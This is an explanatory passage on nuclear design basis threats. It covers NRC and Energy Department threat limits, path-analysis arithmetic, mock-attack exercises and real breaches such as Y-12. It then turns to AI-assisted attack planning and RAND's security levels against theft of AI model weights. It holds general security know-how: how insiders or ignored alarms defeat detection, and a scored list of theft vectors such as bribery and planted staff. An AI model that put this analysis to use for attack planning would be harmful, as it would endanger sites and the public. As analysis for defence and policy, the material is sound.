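A DBT therefore combines an estimate of the real adversary with a decision about how much of the threat an operator must be able to meet. Officials may approve it while believing that a more capable adversary exists, in which case they know that the first condition is false for the operator's defences alone. Outsiders can't tell whether caution or cost had more influence, because they see neither the original attributes nor the adjusted ones.

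Threats above the limit are beyond the design basis, and the state has the main responsibility for them because, according to the IAEA, an operator may not have the resources to meet them. A power company can hire guards, but few people would expect it to fight off an army. The operator may still help to slow an attack or limit its consequences, and the state should include such attacks in its contingency plans. An attack beyond the design basis is not necessarily unlikely, since the term describes who is mainly responsible for responding.

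Regulators can use the DBT's limit to decide which protections a site needs. Under the NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), proposed in June, an operator could analyse whether its site has any "achievable target sets". These are combinations of equipment and other safeguards that the DBT adversary could defeat, causing a release of radiation above set doses that nobody could prevent in time. Operators who showed that no such set existed, without relying on guards or on any action by staff, would be exempt from most of the main physical protection rule for power reactors. This exemption makes sense for a reactor whose design prevents a large release, but the analysis covers only adversaries within the DBT. If the real attackers were slightly stronger, the site might have no armed force to defend it.

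### Representative threat statements

A DBT requires expertise from both the regulator and the operator. For material or sites that could do less harm, a state can write a representative threat statement instead. Officials base it on the same national assessment but usually work less rigorously, and they don't tailor it to a particular site.

The two documents also have different readers. An operator who receives a DBT knows what the adversary can do and must design a defence. Regulators keep a representative threat statement to themselves, work out the attack scenarios, and issue specific rules. A hospital with a powerful radioactive source, for example, might be ordered to install a locked room and an alarm without being told who might come for the source. Such rules are easier to follow and inspect. But the hospital could follow all of them and still be open to an attack the regulator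 overlooked, and its staff would have little basis for noticing the gap.

The IAEA recommends that states consider a DBT for the most sensitive nuclear material and for sites where sabotage could cause severe radiological harm. It suggests considering one for less dangerous sites too if a group is known to intend an attack, if a very capable group's intentions are unclear, or if officials have too little reliable information.

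States can also combine the approaches, as the United States does. American reactor operators must defend against the DBT, but the NRC also requires specific measures, including at least ten armed responders at each site. The NRC's June proposal would remove that minimum and let operators work out how many they need. The number would then depend more on the DBT and on how well operators test their defences against it.

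### Why testing needs scenarios

Officials can describe everything that attackers have without specifying how the attackers will use it. Twelve people with explosives could blow open a gate, or hide the explosives in a delivery and wait. So somebody has to imagine attacks to check the second condition, that the defence holds against everything within the bound.

The IAEA therefore asks for attack scenarios that cover "all credible combinations" of the attributes in the DBT, including insiders who work with outsiders and computer attacks that support physical ones. For instance, armed attackers might enter with electronically forged passes.

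The public US wording allows 216 combinations of attack, before considering entry point, target or time of day. Attackers may use force, stealth or deception, arrange themselves in four ways, and have inside help that is active, passive or both. They may have a vehicle bomb on land, one on water, or none, and they may or may not add a computer attack. Multiplying these options gives 3 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 216. Analysts can't work through every version of each combination, so they have to decide which are credible and which would test the defence hardest, and they can overlook an important one.

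So analysts have to enumerate scenarios again at this step. This is easier than it was for the owner of the bronze statue, because the DBT already specifies what the attackers can bring. Analysts don't have to argue about whether the attackers would have explosives, only about how they would use them. They can also search physical routes more systematically than tricks.

### Path analysis

In path analysis, analysts draw the site as a diagram of areas and the barriers between them. They assign each fence, door, wall and tunnel a crossing time and a probability that guards detect somebody passing through it. A path is any sequence of barrier crossings that leads from outside the site to the target.

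These numbers depend on the DBT. Suppose a door takes five minutes to open with hand tools and thirty seconds with explosives. If the DBT includes explosives, the adversary needs four and a half minutes less on every path through the door.

For the defence to succeed, guards have to reach the attackers before they finish (interruption) and then stop them (neutralisation). An alarm helps only if the attackers still need more time than the guards take to arrive. Take a path with three sensors and guards who arrive 150 seconds after an alarm:

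| Sensor | Chance of detection | Attackers' work left after the sensor | In time for a 150-second response? | In time for a 200-second response? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fence | 0.5 | 300 seconds | Yes | Yes |
| Outer door | 0.8 | 180 seconds | Yes | No |
| Inner door | 0.9 | 60 seconds | No | No |

The best sensor is useless because its alarm comes too late. The attackers avoid interruption if the fence and the outer door both miss them, so the probability of interruption is

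1 − (1 − 0.5) × (1 − 0.8) = 0.90.

If the guards win 85 per cent of the fights they reach in time, the defence works with probability 0.90 × 0.85 = 0.765. If they take 200 seconds to respond, only the fence gives enough warning, and the probability falls to 0.5 × 0.85 = 0.425.

A 50-second delay therefore removes almost half of the site's protection, and the whole loss occurs when the response time passes 180 seconds. In practice, response times vary from one alarm to the next. If guards took 150 seconds to respond to half of the alarms and 200 seconds to respond to the other half, the result would be 0.595.

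The operator can use the same arithmetic to decide what to fix. A perfect sensor on the inner door would change nothing. With a 200-second response, a barrier that added 30 seconds of work after the outer door would make the outer door's sensor useful again and restore the result to 0.765. The same barrier outside the fence would not help, because attackers could spend as long as they liked getting through it without setting off an alarm.

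These calculations assume that the sensors miss attackers independently. The DBT adversary may have inside help, so analysts must also consider an insider who switches alarms off. If the technician disables the outer door's sensor, the site has only the fence to rely on, even with the faster response. An insider who could silence every alarm would reduce the result to zero.

Attackers choose their own path, so the site's score is the score of its weakest path. Suppose a second path, through the river water intake, scores 0.612. The site then scores 0.612, and spending more to protect the first path doesn't raise that score. A diagram can contain far more paths than an analyst could picture one by one. Four layers with five ways through each give 625 paths, and a computer can score them all.

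For the routes in its diagram, path analysis comes close to a cryptographic proof, because it covers all of them, including those nobody thought to examine. But it doesn't cover routes missing from the diagram. If the builders left an unrecorded cable tunnel with no sensors, the chance of interrupting attackers who use it is zero, but the official score remains 0.612. The score can also be too high if the analyst overlooks a method of attack. For example, attackers with forged passes might open a door in five seconds when the analyst expected it to delay them for two minutes.

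The DBT also does not set a minimum score. A score of 0.765 means that nearly one attack in four on that path succeeds, even though the attackers are within the bound. The NRC currently requires "high assurance" of protection, which is not a numerical threshold. Its June proposal would change this to "reasonable assurance", which the commissioners decided in 2016 means the same thing.

### Force-on-force exercises

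The NRC has held mock attacks, called force-on-force exercises, since 1991 to test whether guards would defeat attackers, which calculations can't show (NRC, *Backgrounder on Force-on-Force Security Inspections*). US law has required the exercises at least once every three years since 2005, and they must simulate the DBT as far as practicable.

An inspection starts with table-top drills, in which participants work through attacks on paper. Planners use the results to design commando-style attacks to probe for weaknesses. According to the NRC's *Frequently Asked Questions About Force-on-Force Security Exercises at Nuclear Power Plants*, serving members of US special operations forces help write the scenarios and advise the mock attackers. The attackers then try to reach equipment that protects the reactor or its spent fuel and simulate destroying it, while the site's guards try to stop them.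 Lasers are used instead of bullets so that observers can judge who has been hit.

Plant operators used to assemble the attacking teams, and often included guards from their own sites. A standing team, the composite adversary force, has since replaced those teams. The industry pays for it, but the NRC sets its specifications (NRC, 2013). If inspectors find a deficiency, they stay at the site until the operator has put temporary measures in place.

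If the guards lose an exercise, that is strong evidence that attackers within the DBT could succeed, and it often shows how. A win is much weaker evidence that the guards could stop such attackers, because they have beaten only one attack and knew that an exercise was coming. The NRC warns sites in advance, partly for safety.

There are also too few exercises to establish a success rate. A site that would lose three in ten of the attacks inspectors might stage would still win both of two exercises 49 per cent of the time. To be 95 per cent confident that guards win at least nine times in ten, inspectors would need to see 29 victories in a row, which would take more than 40 years at two exercises every three years. Exercises are more useful for finding particular faults and for checking the figures in a path analysis, such as how long guards take to arrive.

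NRC staff accept some of these limits. In the NRC's *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (2026), they warned that a single exercise may end quickly or test only one kind of route or method of attack, which leaves most of the guards with little to do. They recommended two exercises per inspection and described a scoring system, which the industry is developing, that would cap the number of DBT attributes in any one scenario. A cap should make exercises at different sites easier to compare. But an attack that combined more attributes than the cap allows could be within the DBT and never appear in an exercise. Operators would still have to defend against it, and only paper analysis would show that they could.

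The commissioners went further in April 2026 and decided to phase out NRC-led exercises by 2028, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). Operators will then run the exercises, and NRC staff will observe one instead of the two they had recommended. The NRC will also stop labelling the outcomes "effective", "ineffective" or "indeterminate".

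Jeremy Groom, a senior NRC official, told Nuclear News that operators know their sites better than the regulator does, so their involvement will make the scenarios more realistic. He also expects both sides to learn more once they stop thinking about who won. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026) objects that the change weakens an independent check.

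Groom has a point about realism, because the DBT adversary may have inside help and people who work at a site can design an attack that uses it. But an operator has reason to prefer an attack that its guards can beat, and knows best how to design one. The NRC will still choose the target and approve the scenario, but this check depends on whether its reviewers can recognise an easy attack on a site they know less well than the operator does.

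## How design basis threats have held up since the 1970s

Mock attacks can test guards against the adversary in the DBT, but not whether the DBT describes the right adversary. The best evidence on that is what real attackers have done. No attacker has caused a release of radiation from an American reactor in the almost fifty years that the United States has had DBTs. As with the bronze statue, a clean record is weak evidence, since perhaps nobody capable has tried. The times officials had to change the limit and the cases where intruders got further than they should have are more informative.

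### A station wagon and a truck bomb

The NRC's first DBTs described a small ground force. Until 2001, the reactor DBT assumed a single team of three attackers with help from an insider, according to *Protecting U.S. Nuclear Facilities from Terrorist Attack* (Kirkham and Kuperman, 2013). The number was low because intelligence agencies expected to detect any conspiracy of more than a few people. The limit therefore depended on how well the agencies could detect plots, as well as on how strong terrorists were. For roughly its first fifteen years, the reactor DBT also left out vehicles.

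On 7 February 1993, a man who had recently been in hospital for mental illness drove a station wagon through a gate at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and then through the roll-up door of the turbine building (Lochbaum 2018, *Three Mile Island Intruder*). Guards took four hours to find him. He was unarmed and never entered the areas that hold the plant's vital equipment, but the NRC's *Issue 177* records that the security rules had not effectively dealt with an intruder using a vehicle in this way. Later that month, terrorists set off a vehicle bomb at the World Trade Center.

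On 1 August 1994 the NRC added two threats to the DBT: a vehicle that carries attackers and their equipment towards vital areas, and a vehicle bomb. It also required plants to install barriers. Neither threat was hard to imagine in 1979, when cars and explosives were common. The NRC added them eighteen months after people had used vehicles in both ways, and until then the DBT covered only attackers on foot.

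### Nineteen men in four teams

Nineteen attackers took part in the attacks of 11 September 2001, about six times as many as the DBT assumed. They used airliners as weapons, which the DBT didn't include. The agencies had also failed to detect the conspiracy, which removed the reason for assuming such a small team. Reactors may have escaped partly by luck. The plotters had considered attacking nuclear plants but, according to Kirkham and Kuperman, dropped the idea because they wrongly believed that the plants' airspace was restricted and that any aircraft entering it would be shot down.

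The NRC ordered a stronger DBT on 29 April 2003 and gave plants until 29 October 2004 to meet it. It had ordered other security measures in the meantime, but for more than three years after the September 11 attacks, no reactor had to meet a DBT that took account of them. By June 2004, the industry estimated that it had spent over $1.2 billion on security since the attacks, an average of about $18 million at each of 65 sites.

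The new number of attackers is secret. Kirkham and Kuperman cite one press report that it was less than double the old figure, and another that it was five or six. NRC staff based the number on the size of terrorist cells worldwide. They reasoned that a larger cell would be more likely to be detected, and that several cells like those of 2001 would not necessarily choose the same plant.

Before the NRC turned its orders into a regulation in 2007, it invited comments, and several members of the public asked why plants did not have to defend against nineteen attackers, the number of hijackers on September 11, 2001. The NRC answered in *Design Basis Threat* (2007) that one official report on terrorism had described four separate hijackings, but acknowledged that the FBI had counted a single act by four coordinated teams. The NRC had also commissioned a statistical analysis of hundreds of attacks,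 including the few very large ones.

How one counts the attacks of 2001 matters less than this exchange suggests, because whoever could prepare nineteen people without being caught could, in principle, have sent them all to one place. A better argument for a smaller number is that a team planning to storm a guarded site needs heavier weapons and more rehearsal than hijackers with box cutters, and so has more chances to be caught. That is plausible, but the same kind of reasoning had produced the figure of three.

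In November 2007, eight months after the NRC published its rule, two teams of four gunmen attacked the Pelindaba nuclear research centre in South Africa from opposite sides. One team spent 45 minutes inside and broke into the emergency control centre. The attack involved eight gunmen, more than either press report gives for the American DBT.

### What private guards can reasonably face

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined how the NRC had arrived at its 2003 limit. Its auditors saw the secret details, and their report, *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006), described the process as generally logical and well defined. For each capability that terrorists had shown, NRC staff asked who had used it, where, how often, against what kind of target, and how easily others could buy it.

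The trouble came with the consultation. In January 2003 the staff sent a draft to the industry, other agencies and state governments, and they went on analysing intelligence while the comments came in. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, objected to several items:

| Item | The industry's objection | What NRC staff then recommended | What the commissioners decided |
|---|---|---|---|
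| Vehicle bomb | The size was improbable, police would probably detect it, and some sites lacked land for barriers far enough away | The smaller size that the industry had proposed | Accepted |
| Weapons | One would make existing bullet-resistant shielding obsolete; another would cost $1 million to $7 million a site, and up to $2 million a year after that | Several removed, others kept | Two more removed |
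| Violent insider | $2 million to $8 million a site for equipment, and $5 million a year for staff | Kept | Kept, but a programme of staff checks could count as reducing the likelihood |

The commissioners also reduced the weight of equipment that each attacker could carry. Kirkham and Kuperman identify the two weapons the commissioners removed as rocket-propelled grenades and .50-calibre sniper rifles. Staff had given good reasons to include both. Authorities had found one in weapons caches inside the United States, and the other appeared in captured terrorist training videos and was easy to obtain.

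On the industry's own figures, defending all 65 sites against the weapon it considered would have cost between $65 million and $455 million for equipment, plus up to $130 million a year. That is a serious expense, though even the upper figure for equipment is well under half of what the sites had already spent.

GAO concluded that the process made it appear that the NRC had based changes on what the industry thought was feasible to defend against. The staff had made changes the industry wanted even though the intelligence had not changed. Danielle Brian of the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, told Congress that the auditors had detailed the industry's "inappropriate influence" (*Testimony of POGO's Danielle Brian before House Subcommittee on National Security*), but they had raised it only as a possibility.

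GAO also complained that the commissioners had no stated criteria for what a private guard force could reasonably be expected to defend against. Commissioners gave different reasons for their votes, such as cost, practicality, or the view that a weapon was typical of an enemy state. A rule from 1967, when officials worried that Cuba might attack reactors in Florida, exempts operators from defending against enemy states.

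The NRC replied that it had deliberately run the analysis and the consultation at the same time to strengthen security quickly after 2001, and had since gone back to doing one after the other. Its officials said the changes came from further analysis of the intelligence and of what defences were reasonable. They thought that detailed criteria would restrict the commissioners' judgement and that the voting record explained the decisions well enough.

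Haste explains why the two processes overlapped, but not why the staff chose exactly the bomb size the industry had proposed. The objection about shielding is also a poor reason to leave a weapon out, because designers particularly need to know about weapons that defeat the current shields. Under the IAEA's later guidance, officials should ignore existing defences when they judge what an adversary could do.

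The NRC's position on cost is hard to reconcile with what GAO found. In 2007 the commissioners wrote that the law forbids them to consider cost when deciding how much protection is adequate, and that they had not done so. But in 2003 they had asked staff to study the cost of defending against one of the removed weapons, and one commissioner told GAO that he had supported including a weapon because the defence against it was affordable. A test of what is "reasonable" for private guards allows commissioners to consider cost implicitly.

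### Aircraft

The 2007 rule drew 919 comments, and about 820 of them asked for protection against aircraft. Many wanted "beamhenges", frames of steel beams and cables that would stand some distance from a reactor and break up an airliner before it hit. The NRC refused and left aircraft out of the DBT.

Its main reason was that stopping an airliner takes missiles or fighter aircraft, which private guards can't have. That is a good reason not to ask a power company to shoot down a plane, but it doesn't apply to a steel frame, which needs no weapons or split-second decisions. For the frames, the NRC relied on its claim that existing measures would limit the damage enough. In February 2002 it had ordered plants to prepare for losing large areas to fire or explosion, whatever the cause. It had also commissioned engineering studies of a few plants, which found that an airliner was unlikely both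 to damage the core and to release enough radioactivity to affect public health.

The order has an advantage over any DBT, because a plan to keep the fuel cool after losing half a building doesn't depend on who destroyed it or how. But the plans still have to work, and when NRC inspectors looked at them in 2002 and 2003, they found large differences between plants and the agency had to issue more guidance.

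The NRC later required designers of new reactors to assess the impact of a large aircraft and include features that would reduce the harm. It did not require the same changes to existing reactors. Kirkham and Kuperman call this inconsistent. If containment buildings already resist airliners, they argue, new designs shouldn't need the rule, and if the buildings don't resist them, old reactors need it more. The NRC presented the rule as an extra margin of safety. Changing a design is usually much cheaper than altering a finished building, so treating new and existing reactors differently could be sensible, but cost has no bearing on which of them a terrorist would attack.

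### The Energy Department's changing limit

The US Department of Energy guards nuclear weapons and bomb material and sets its own DBT. The attacks of 2001 made the old DBT obsolete, and according to GAO's *Nuclear Security* the department took almost two years to replace it. It then kept revising the new one. The details are classified, so the numbers of attackers below come from POGO's *Transforming US Strategic Posture and Weapons Complex* (2009) and *In the Midst of Nuclear Weapons Site Security Test Failures* (2008).

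| Issued | Assumed adversary | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| May 2003 | Stronger than before, but in most cases weaker than in an important intelligence assessment | Replaced after 17 months |
| October 2004 | Close to nineteen attackers, with deadlier weapons and much larger truck bombs | Sites had until 2008 to comply, but the department decided after 13 months that it would cost too much |
| November 2005 | About three quarters of the 2001 number at most sites | Two months later the head of the department's weapons agency concluded that budget caps made it unachievable |
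| 2008 | Varies by site; the strictest level, close to that of 2004, applies where staff assemble or transport warheads | The department also dropped the name "design basis threat" |

The November 2005 design basis threat assumed an attacking force about a quarter smaller than the October 2004 version did, a reduction that would take nineteen attackers to about fourteen. It is hard to believe that terrorists had lost that much strength in thirteen months. Lobsenz reported that some people jokingly called the 2005 version the "dollar-based threat". According to POGO, meeting these standards could cost hundreds of millions of dollars or even billions.

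The department could argue that a limited budget should go first to the places where a theft would be worst, and the 2008 policy did keep the strictest standard for warheads. A state is also entitled to decide how much protection it will pay for. But if it lowers the assumed threat to fit the budget, readers can't tell how much risk it has chosen to accept. The department could have kept the estimate at nineteen and stated openly that most sites were funded to stop fourteen.

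The changes also left sites without a stable standard to plan for. Barriers and guard forces take years to plan and build, and the 2004 version was dropped before any site had to meet it. Kirkham and Kuperman wrote in 2013 that sites still had to defend against the 2003 version while planning for the 2008 version.

### Defeats inside the limit

So far the question has been whether the limit was high enough. Sites have also done badly against attackers well within it.

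By 1 November 2005 the NRC had tested 20 of the 65 reactor sites against the new DBT, and it told GAO that the sites had generally performed well. GAO read nine of the inspection reports and found problems in four. In one exercise the attackers destroyed three of the four pieces of equipment they targeted, because too little was in place to delay them.

The auditors also watched an inspection in which some or all of the attackers got inside the protected area in each of three mock attacks. In two, they reached their targets, although faulty use of the laser equipment and poorly trained referees left it unclear whether the guards had "killed" them first. NRC inspectors noticed that guards left their outside posts once they had counted as many attackers as the DBT assumes. Those guards had been covering a hole in the perimeter, so an additional attacker could have walked in through it. They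 had treated the DBT, which is meant as a planning assumption for designers, as the actual number of attackers.

The owner spent $37 million over the next six months, about twice what the average site had spent since 2001. It raised guard posts, demolished buildings that gave attackers cover, and added cameras. The site then passed a second inspection. This is the best argument for mock attacks, since the site had impressed the auditors and its faults appeared only when somebody staged one.

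A pass deserves less trust. Before one exercise, an employee on a safety inspection made gestures that may have shown the guards which targets to expect. The attacks usually began soon after the agreed period opened, which made them easier to anticipate. Exercises also ended as soon as the guards won, so if they stopped the attackers at the fence, the site's inner defences went untested. At one site, inspectors found that the target list omitted the control room and the spent fuel pool. Operators are due to run the exercises themselves by 2028, and the NRC no longer labels the outcomes, so outsiders will find it even harder to judge what a pass is worth.

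The clearest failure against attackers within the design basis threat happened on 28 July 2012 at Y-12, the complex in Tennessee that stores the country's bomb-grade uranium. Three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through the fences, reached the uranium building, and defaced it with spray paint and blood. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach* (2012) blamed "multiple system failures on several levels". Guards had responded ineptly to alarms, managers had failed to maintain critical equipment, and the site had relied too much on stopgap measures to compensate for broken equipment.

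A stronger DBT would not have helped. Y-12 already had to defend against a force of armed attackers, and the camera would have been broken whether the department assumed fourteen of them or nineteen. The activists painted a wall, which falls far short of removing uranium, but they crossed an area that was supposed to stop the assumed adversary, and they had neither its skills nor its weapons.

The path analysis in the previous section shows how this can happen to a site that looks safe on paper. In that example the defence worked with probability 0.765, assuming guards act on every alarm. If they dismiss half of all alarms at random as false, the chances of detection fall to 0.25 at the fence and 0.4 at the outer door, and the probability that the defence works falls to 0.47. If they instead ignore every alarm on half of all nights, perhaps because a faulty sensor keeps going off, that probability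 is only 0.38, because the alarms now fail together.

After the break-in, inspectors came to check the guards. The day before a written test, one inspector found a copy of it in the patrol vehicle of an official from the guard contractor, according to the DOE Office of Inspector General. Security Magazine's *Report Blames DOE for Compromised Security Test at Y-12* reports that the questions had circulated widely among the guards, and the test had to be rewritten.

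### Is the limit worth having?

One of the two main complaints about the American DBTs is that the limit follows past attacks and present budgets. The dates support this, since vehicles were added after 1993 and larger, coordinated teams after 2001. The NRC more or less concedes the point about past attacks. In 2007 it wrote that nobody can address every possible scenario because there is no limit to what people can conceive, so its staff consider tactics that adversaries have used, discussed or trained for. This is a sensible way to keep the list finite, but it means the DBT will usually miss the first use of a new method.

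The other complaint is about secrecy. The public has had to rely on leaks for even basic facts, such as the number of attackers. Some independent checking is still possible, since GAO's auditors saw the documents and found real faults. But GAO looked because a member of Congress asked it to, and nothing guarantees that somebody will ask again.

In defence of the DBT, Kirkham and Kuperman point out that it gives officials a baseline for judging changes to a site's protection, a profile to compare with new intelligence, and a common standard within each agency. They considered alternatives, including game theory, but doubted that these would necessarily allocate money better. GAO saw a clear connection between the 2003 DBT and what the plants then built, such as a second, outer ring of vehicle barriers. A vague duty to be secure might not have produced those barriers, and would have provided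 no agreed attack to test them against.

The DBT is also meant to divide responsibility between the operator and the state, but the line is less clear in practice. Several commenters on the draft rule asked the NRC to draw a definite line, and in 2007 it replied that this was neither possible nor desirable. The NRC expects guards to resist a force stronger than the DBT, though with gradually less success, while federal and local authorities send whatever help is needed.

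That help may come too late. POGO, citing Energy Department timelines, told Congress that a police tactical team would need an hour and a half to two hours to arrive and fully engage attackers. The Union of Concerned Scientists estimates that well-trained attackers, once inside a reactor site, could do enough damage within minutes to cause a meltdown. Both groups want stronger security and may have chosen pessimistic figures. But if the figures are roughly right, the operator's guards will fight alone against an attack of any size. The state can help mainly beforehand, by finding the plotters or keeping them off aircraft. So a low limit still depends on the agencies detecting large conspiracies, as it did before 2001.

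Kirkham and Kuperman propose one DBT for every site where theft or sabotage could be catastrophic, with the government supplying whatever protection the operator can't. This would remove the temptation to understate the threat to save money. At present, research reactors that hold weapons-usable uranium don't have to meet the NRC's DBT, though a bomb made from their uranium would be no less destructive. The proposal would cost more. It also deliberately gives up some ability to spend most where the danger is greatest, because Kirkham and Kuperman doubt that officials can rank these dangers reliably.

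### Drones, computers and artificial intelligence

The NRC added computer attack to its DBT in 2007, after a member of the public asked for it. Drones fit the existing rules less well, because the public text mentions only land and water vehicles. NRC staff left out infiltration by air in 2003 because terrorists had rarely used it against fixed sites, and the commissioners left out airliners because stopping them takes military weapons. Neither reason justifies leaving out a small drone that films the guards' positions or drops an explosive on a camera just before a ground assault. An operator could at least hide the positions and install a backup camera. The NRC keeps the details of the adversary in secret documents, which it can revise without a new rule as long as they stay within the public text. A plant may therefore have instructions on drones that outsiders can't see.

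Artificial intelligence could change what attackers know. In 2025 the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, brought nuclear security experts together with people from AI companies to discuss the risk. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance* (Lackner and Kara, 2025) divides an attack into choosing a target, planning, and carrying it out. The experts generally expected AI to help most with the first two. Licence applications, environmental reviews and court records already contain a lot of information about nuclear plants, but they are so numerous and technical that few attackers could use them. A model could combine them, infer a site's layout, guess at redacted passages and look for gaps in the plant's own safety analyses. It could also write convincing messages to recruit an insider.

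Attackers would probably still have to physically enter the most dangerous sites. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026) therefore says that AI may speed up existing threats more than it creates new ones, and that physical barriers and mature security practices substantially reduce the risk. Some of the experts also doubted that the newest models add much, since older software can also sift large amounts of data.

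These findings are expert opinion, not test results. The two documents are also not independent, because they draw on the same workshops, which the Forum funded. AI models have become much more capable since those workshops. The Forum says better evidence is hard to get because developers need realistic information about plants' weaknesses to test whether a model could exploit them, and that information is sensitive or classified.

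If the experts are right, AI does not obviously take attackers beyond the American DBT, which already assumes military skills and enough knowledge to find critical equipment. But AI would let more groups reach that level, so an attack as strong as the DBT would become more likely even if the strongest possible attack stayed the same. It could also help attackers find the site that meets the standard least well.

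The assumed number of attackers is more vulnerable to advances in AI. Officials have kept it low, arguing that large groups get caught. If an AI model can do the work of a planner or an engineer, a group small enough to escape notice could attempt an attack that used to require a larger one. The number in the DBT might then still be right, but the DBT would understate what those attackers can do.

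## Security levels defined by class of attacker

A design basis threat gives a nuclear site one adversary to prepare for, or at most a few. Computer systems vary much more in what they hold and who might want it. A company that can easily keep out amateurs may be unable to keep out a foreign intelligence agency, and may own nothing the agency would want. Several organisations have therefore ranked attackers from weak to strong and defined a level of protection for each rank. A system's owner decides which attackers to defend against and looks up the matching level.

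### Earlier schemes

IEC 62443, a series of international standards for the control systems in factories and power grids, has four such levels. Level 1 protects against casual or accidental violations. Levels 2 to 4 protect against deliberate attacks by increasingly capable and motivated people, from those with few resources, generic skills and little motivation at level 2 to those at level 4 who have extensive resources, know control systems well and are highly motivated. The standards don't quantify these terms, so two engineers could disagree about whether a given group's resources are "moderate".

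The Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating products such as smart cards, scores attacks rather than attackers. Evaluators award points for the time an attack takes, the expertise and equipment it needs, how much the attacker must know about the product, and how hard the product is to obtain. An attack that takes an expert a day scores 6 points and one that takes an amateur two months scores 7, if neither needs anything special. The total is the "attack potential" the attack requires. A product earns a rating if evaluators can't find a successful attack below the corresponding score, so the rating still depends on which attacks they think of.

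In 2013 the Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the US Department of Defense, sorted attackers into six tiers by how they get the software flaws they exploit. The lowest two tiers use known flaws, and the middle two discover new ones. The top two are states that can spend billions of dollars over several years to create flaws, for example by tampering with a product before it reaches the buyer. Prompt software updates defend well against the lowest tiers but don't protect against flaws planted in the factory.

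### RAND's five classes of operation

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) sorts attempts to steal weights into five classes by operational capacity (OC). Anthropic and Google now refer to this scheme in their safety policies.

| Class | People | Time | Budget, up to | Starting position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateur attempts | One, with limited professional expertise | Several days | $1,000 | No infrastructure or access |
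| OC2, professional opportunistic efforts | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure, no access |
| OC3, cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Major infrastructure, no access; insiders have far fewer resources but significant access |
| OC4, standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100, from several professions | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, intercepted communications |
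| OC5, top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades |

These figures are rough upper limits. The budget and the number of people both rise tenfold from OC3 to OC4, so spending per person stays at $100,000 even though the work probably takes longer. OC4 mainly adds a state's backing. RAND therefore warns against judging who can afford an attack by what it would cost to develop from nothing. If a state has already paid $500,000 for a way to break into a web browser, it can use the same method on another target for much less.

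The classes describe operations rather than organisations, so the same group can fall into different classes. A capable group of hackers counts as OC2 when it attacks many targets indiscriminately and may count as OC3 when it concentrates on one. The leading states can each run more than a hundred OC4 operations a year, but only a handful of operations in the world qualify as OC5. The class that a company faces therefore depends partly on how much an attacker wants its weights. If a state makes those weights its top priority, the company will face OC5 instead of OC4, even though the state's abilities have not changed.

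RAND then defined five security levels (SL), each of which should thwart the class with the same number.

| Level | What RAND claims for a system at this level | Some of the measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | "can likely thwart amateur attempts" | Multifactor login, access logs, regular software updates |
| SL2 | "can likely thwart most professional opportunistic efforts" | Weights only on servers, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
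| SL3 | "can likely thwart cybercrime syndicates or insider threats" | Interfaces that make copying weights harder, approval by several people, an elite red team |
| SL4 | "can likely thwart most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions" | Special hardware at every external interface, vetting of investors |
| SL5 | "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most top-priority operations" by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone |

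RAND doesn't claim that any level holds against every attack in its class. The definitions of SL2, SL4 and SL5 cover only "most" operations in the class, and the one for SL5 is weaker still, because it requires only that somebody could reasonably claim that the system would probably stop them. In 2024, RAND also thought that nobody could yet build an SL5 system.

This caution is sensible, but it allows for many failures when attackers can try repeatedly. Suppose an SL4 system stops 90 per cent of OC4 operations and faces ten of them over the years. If the outcomes are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. One success is enough, since nobody can take back a copied set of weights.

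### From attackers to measures

To decide what each level should contain, RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. They also listed 38 attack vectors, which are methods that could bring a thief closer to the weights. The vectors fall into nine categories: running unauthorised code, stealing credentials, undermining access controls, bypassing them, attacks specific to AI, unusual access to data or networks, physical entry, attacks through suppliers, and human intelligence such as bribery. The researchers included a vector if they found evidence of its use in a real attack, if several experts vouched for secret cases, or if most experts who commented thought it was new but likely.

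The experts then estimated how likely a single operation in each class would be to succeed with each vector. A score of 1 means a chance of up to 20 per cent, each further point adds 20 percentage points, and 5 means more than 80 per cent. These are some of RAND's scores:

| Attack vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tricking staff (social engineering) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
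| Finding and using an unknown software flaw | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Bribing staff | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Getting an agent hired | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Armed break-in | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Side channels, such as radio emissions | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Military takeover | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

A measure against a vector goes into the lowest level whose attackers score above 1 for that vector. Bribery first scores above 1 at OC3, so measures against it start at SL3. Planting an employee doesn't score above 1 until OC4, so a company that wants only SL3 doesn't need special measures against it. The researchers then adjusted the results in further rounds of consultation, because some measures work better together and the experts wanted several layers of defence.

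RAND therefore defined its levels by class of attacker but based their contents mostly on a list of attacks. It calls the list "not exhaustive" and assumes that attackers, particularly states, have other vectors that security experts don't know about. Many of the national security experts said that the vast majority of well-funded state attacks they knew of had never become public. The list is therefore likely to be least complete for OC4 and OC5, the attackers that SL4 and SL5 are meant to stop.

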